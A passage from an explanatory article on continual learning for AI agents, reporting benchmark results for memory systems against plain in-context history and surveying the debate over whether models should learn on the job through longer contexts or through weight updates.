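| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | $32 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | $18 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 | $14 |

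Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms dedicated memory systems. The average rewards support this, but the evidence on gain is weaker. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as plain context, and Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, which gives somewhat different averages, puts Mem0 ahead, 22.4% to 18.9%. Plain context also had the highest reward on only two of the six tasks. The results do show that a more elaborate memory isn't necessarily better, and ACE cost more than three times as much as plain context with the same model.

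Results also differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On the radio task, a system reports which frequencies are in use, and its score is the overlap between its report and the truth. A transmitter that is silent now may start again later, so a good report includes the frequencies of transmitters detected in earlier scans. With its history in context, GPT-5.4 raised its average score from 0.22 to 0.51. On the clinical studies, hardly any system learned anything.

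In poker, experience could make a model play worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won an average of 2.6 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand when it started afresh every time, but 1.0 when it kept a notepad. The opponents' strategies changed between stages, so notes about one opponent could mislead the model about the next. Even the best system won only 2.9 big blinds per hand, compared with an estimated 9.5 for an expert who knew every opponent's strategy.

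In one recorded failure in the sales task, an agent decided after one round that it had overestimated demand for a type of bed in New York, so it forecast flat sales for five years. A round later, it decided it had underestimated demand, so it forecast growth of about 16% a year. It gave the latest result too much weight relative to earlier evidence, much as language models lean towards the last examples in a prompt.

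In the clinical task, a study lacked some of the variables needed to estimate survival for 28 groups of patients. Earlier studies that the agent had seen included relevant variables, but it failed to recognise this. It decided that the groups did not apply to the current study and gave all 28 the same estimate.

### Longer contexts or new weights

An employee often needs months of experience to become useful in a new job. Researchers disagree about whether an AI system could learn a job by keeping similar experience in its context, or whether that experience has to change its weights.

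Dwarkesh Patel argues for learning through weight updates in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He first describes the laboratories' bet, as he understands it, that training models on millions of tasks with checkable answers should make them good at solving problems and learning within a session. On this view, the models' inefficiency in training would matter little because billions of sessions would benefit from the same training. And if the first six months of a job fit into the context, developers would not need to update the weights.

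Patel doubts that this kind of training will generalise far enough. A developer can have a thousand copies of a model attempt the same programming problem, but can't replay the founding of a company a thousand times, so models have to learn skills of that sort from small amounts of messy experience. He also cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models may do worse at context lengths longer than those they were trained on. Patel reasons that if learning doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones, it may not carry over from office tasks to running a business either.

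He also argues that a model can learn what an organisation really does, and which mistakes the model tends to make there, only by being used. Those lessons are lost unless they reach the weights. Keeping them all as context would require storing more and more of the model's internal activity for a growing number of users. Changing the weights forces the model to compress what it has learned, which he thinks helps it generalise.

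Several researchers are more optimistic, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Amodei has called continual learning "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, also at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In these statements, neither specifies that longer contexts will be the solution. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI is closer to the position Patel describes, because he expects scaling up existing systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees with Patel.

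Six months of work, taken as a thousand hours of reading or conversation at 150 words a minute, comes to roughly nine million words, or about 12 million tokens. The longest contexts mentioned in Transformer hold one to two million. A context six to twelve times as long seems achievable, but images and video would need far more room, and a model would also have to use such a context well. On *Continual Learning Bench*, the best system closed only a quarter of the gap to a perfect score on series of 12 to 120 problems. GPT-5.4 with its whole history in context retained almost no advantage when a task moved to a new stage.

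That counts against relying on context as it works now, but it doesn't show that changing the weights would work better, because Asawa and colleagues didn't test any method that changes them. The robot experiments compare the two more directly. GEN-1.5's success rate rose from 59% with one demonstration in context to 83% after ten training steps on about 50 demonstrations. In Skild AI's tests, one video in context worked about as well as training on 380 demonstrations, reaching 66%, but a model trained on 2,000 reached 86%. Training worked better than context when there were many demonstrations to learn from, but worse when there were very few.

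Updating the weights risks overwriting old knowledge, and Transformer points out that malicious users could corrupt a model that learned from every conversation.

The two sides are also partly discussing different goals. A long context and good notes may be enough for an assistant that has to learn one company's procedures. Patel wants a model that combines what it learns in millions of workplaces, and no single context, however long, contains all of that experience.
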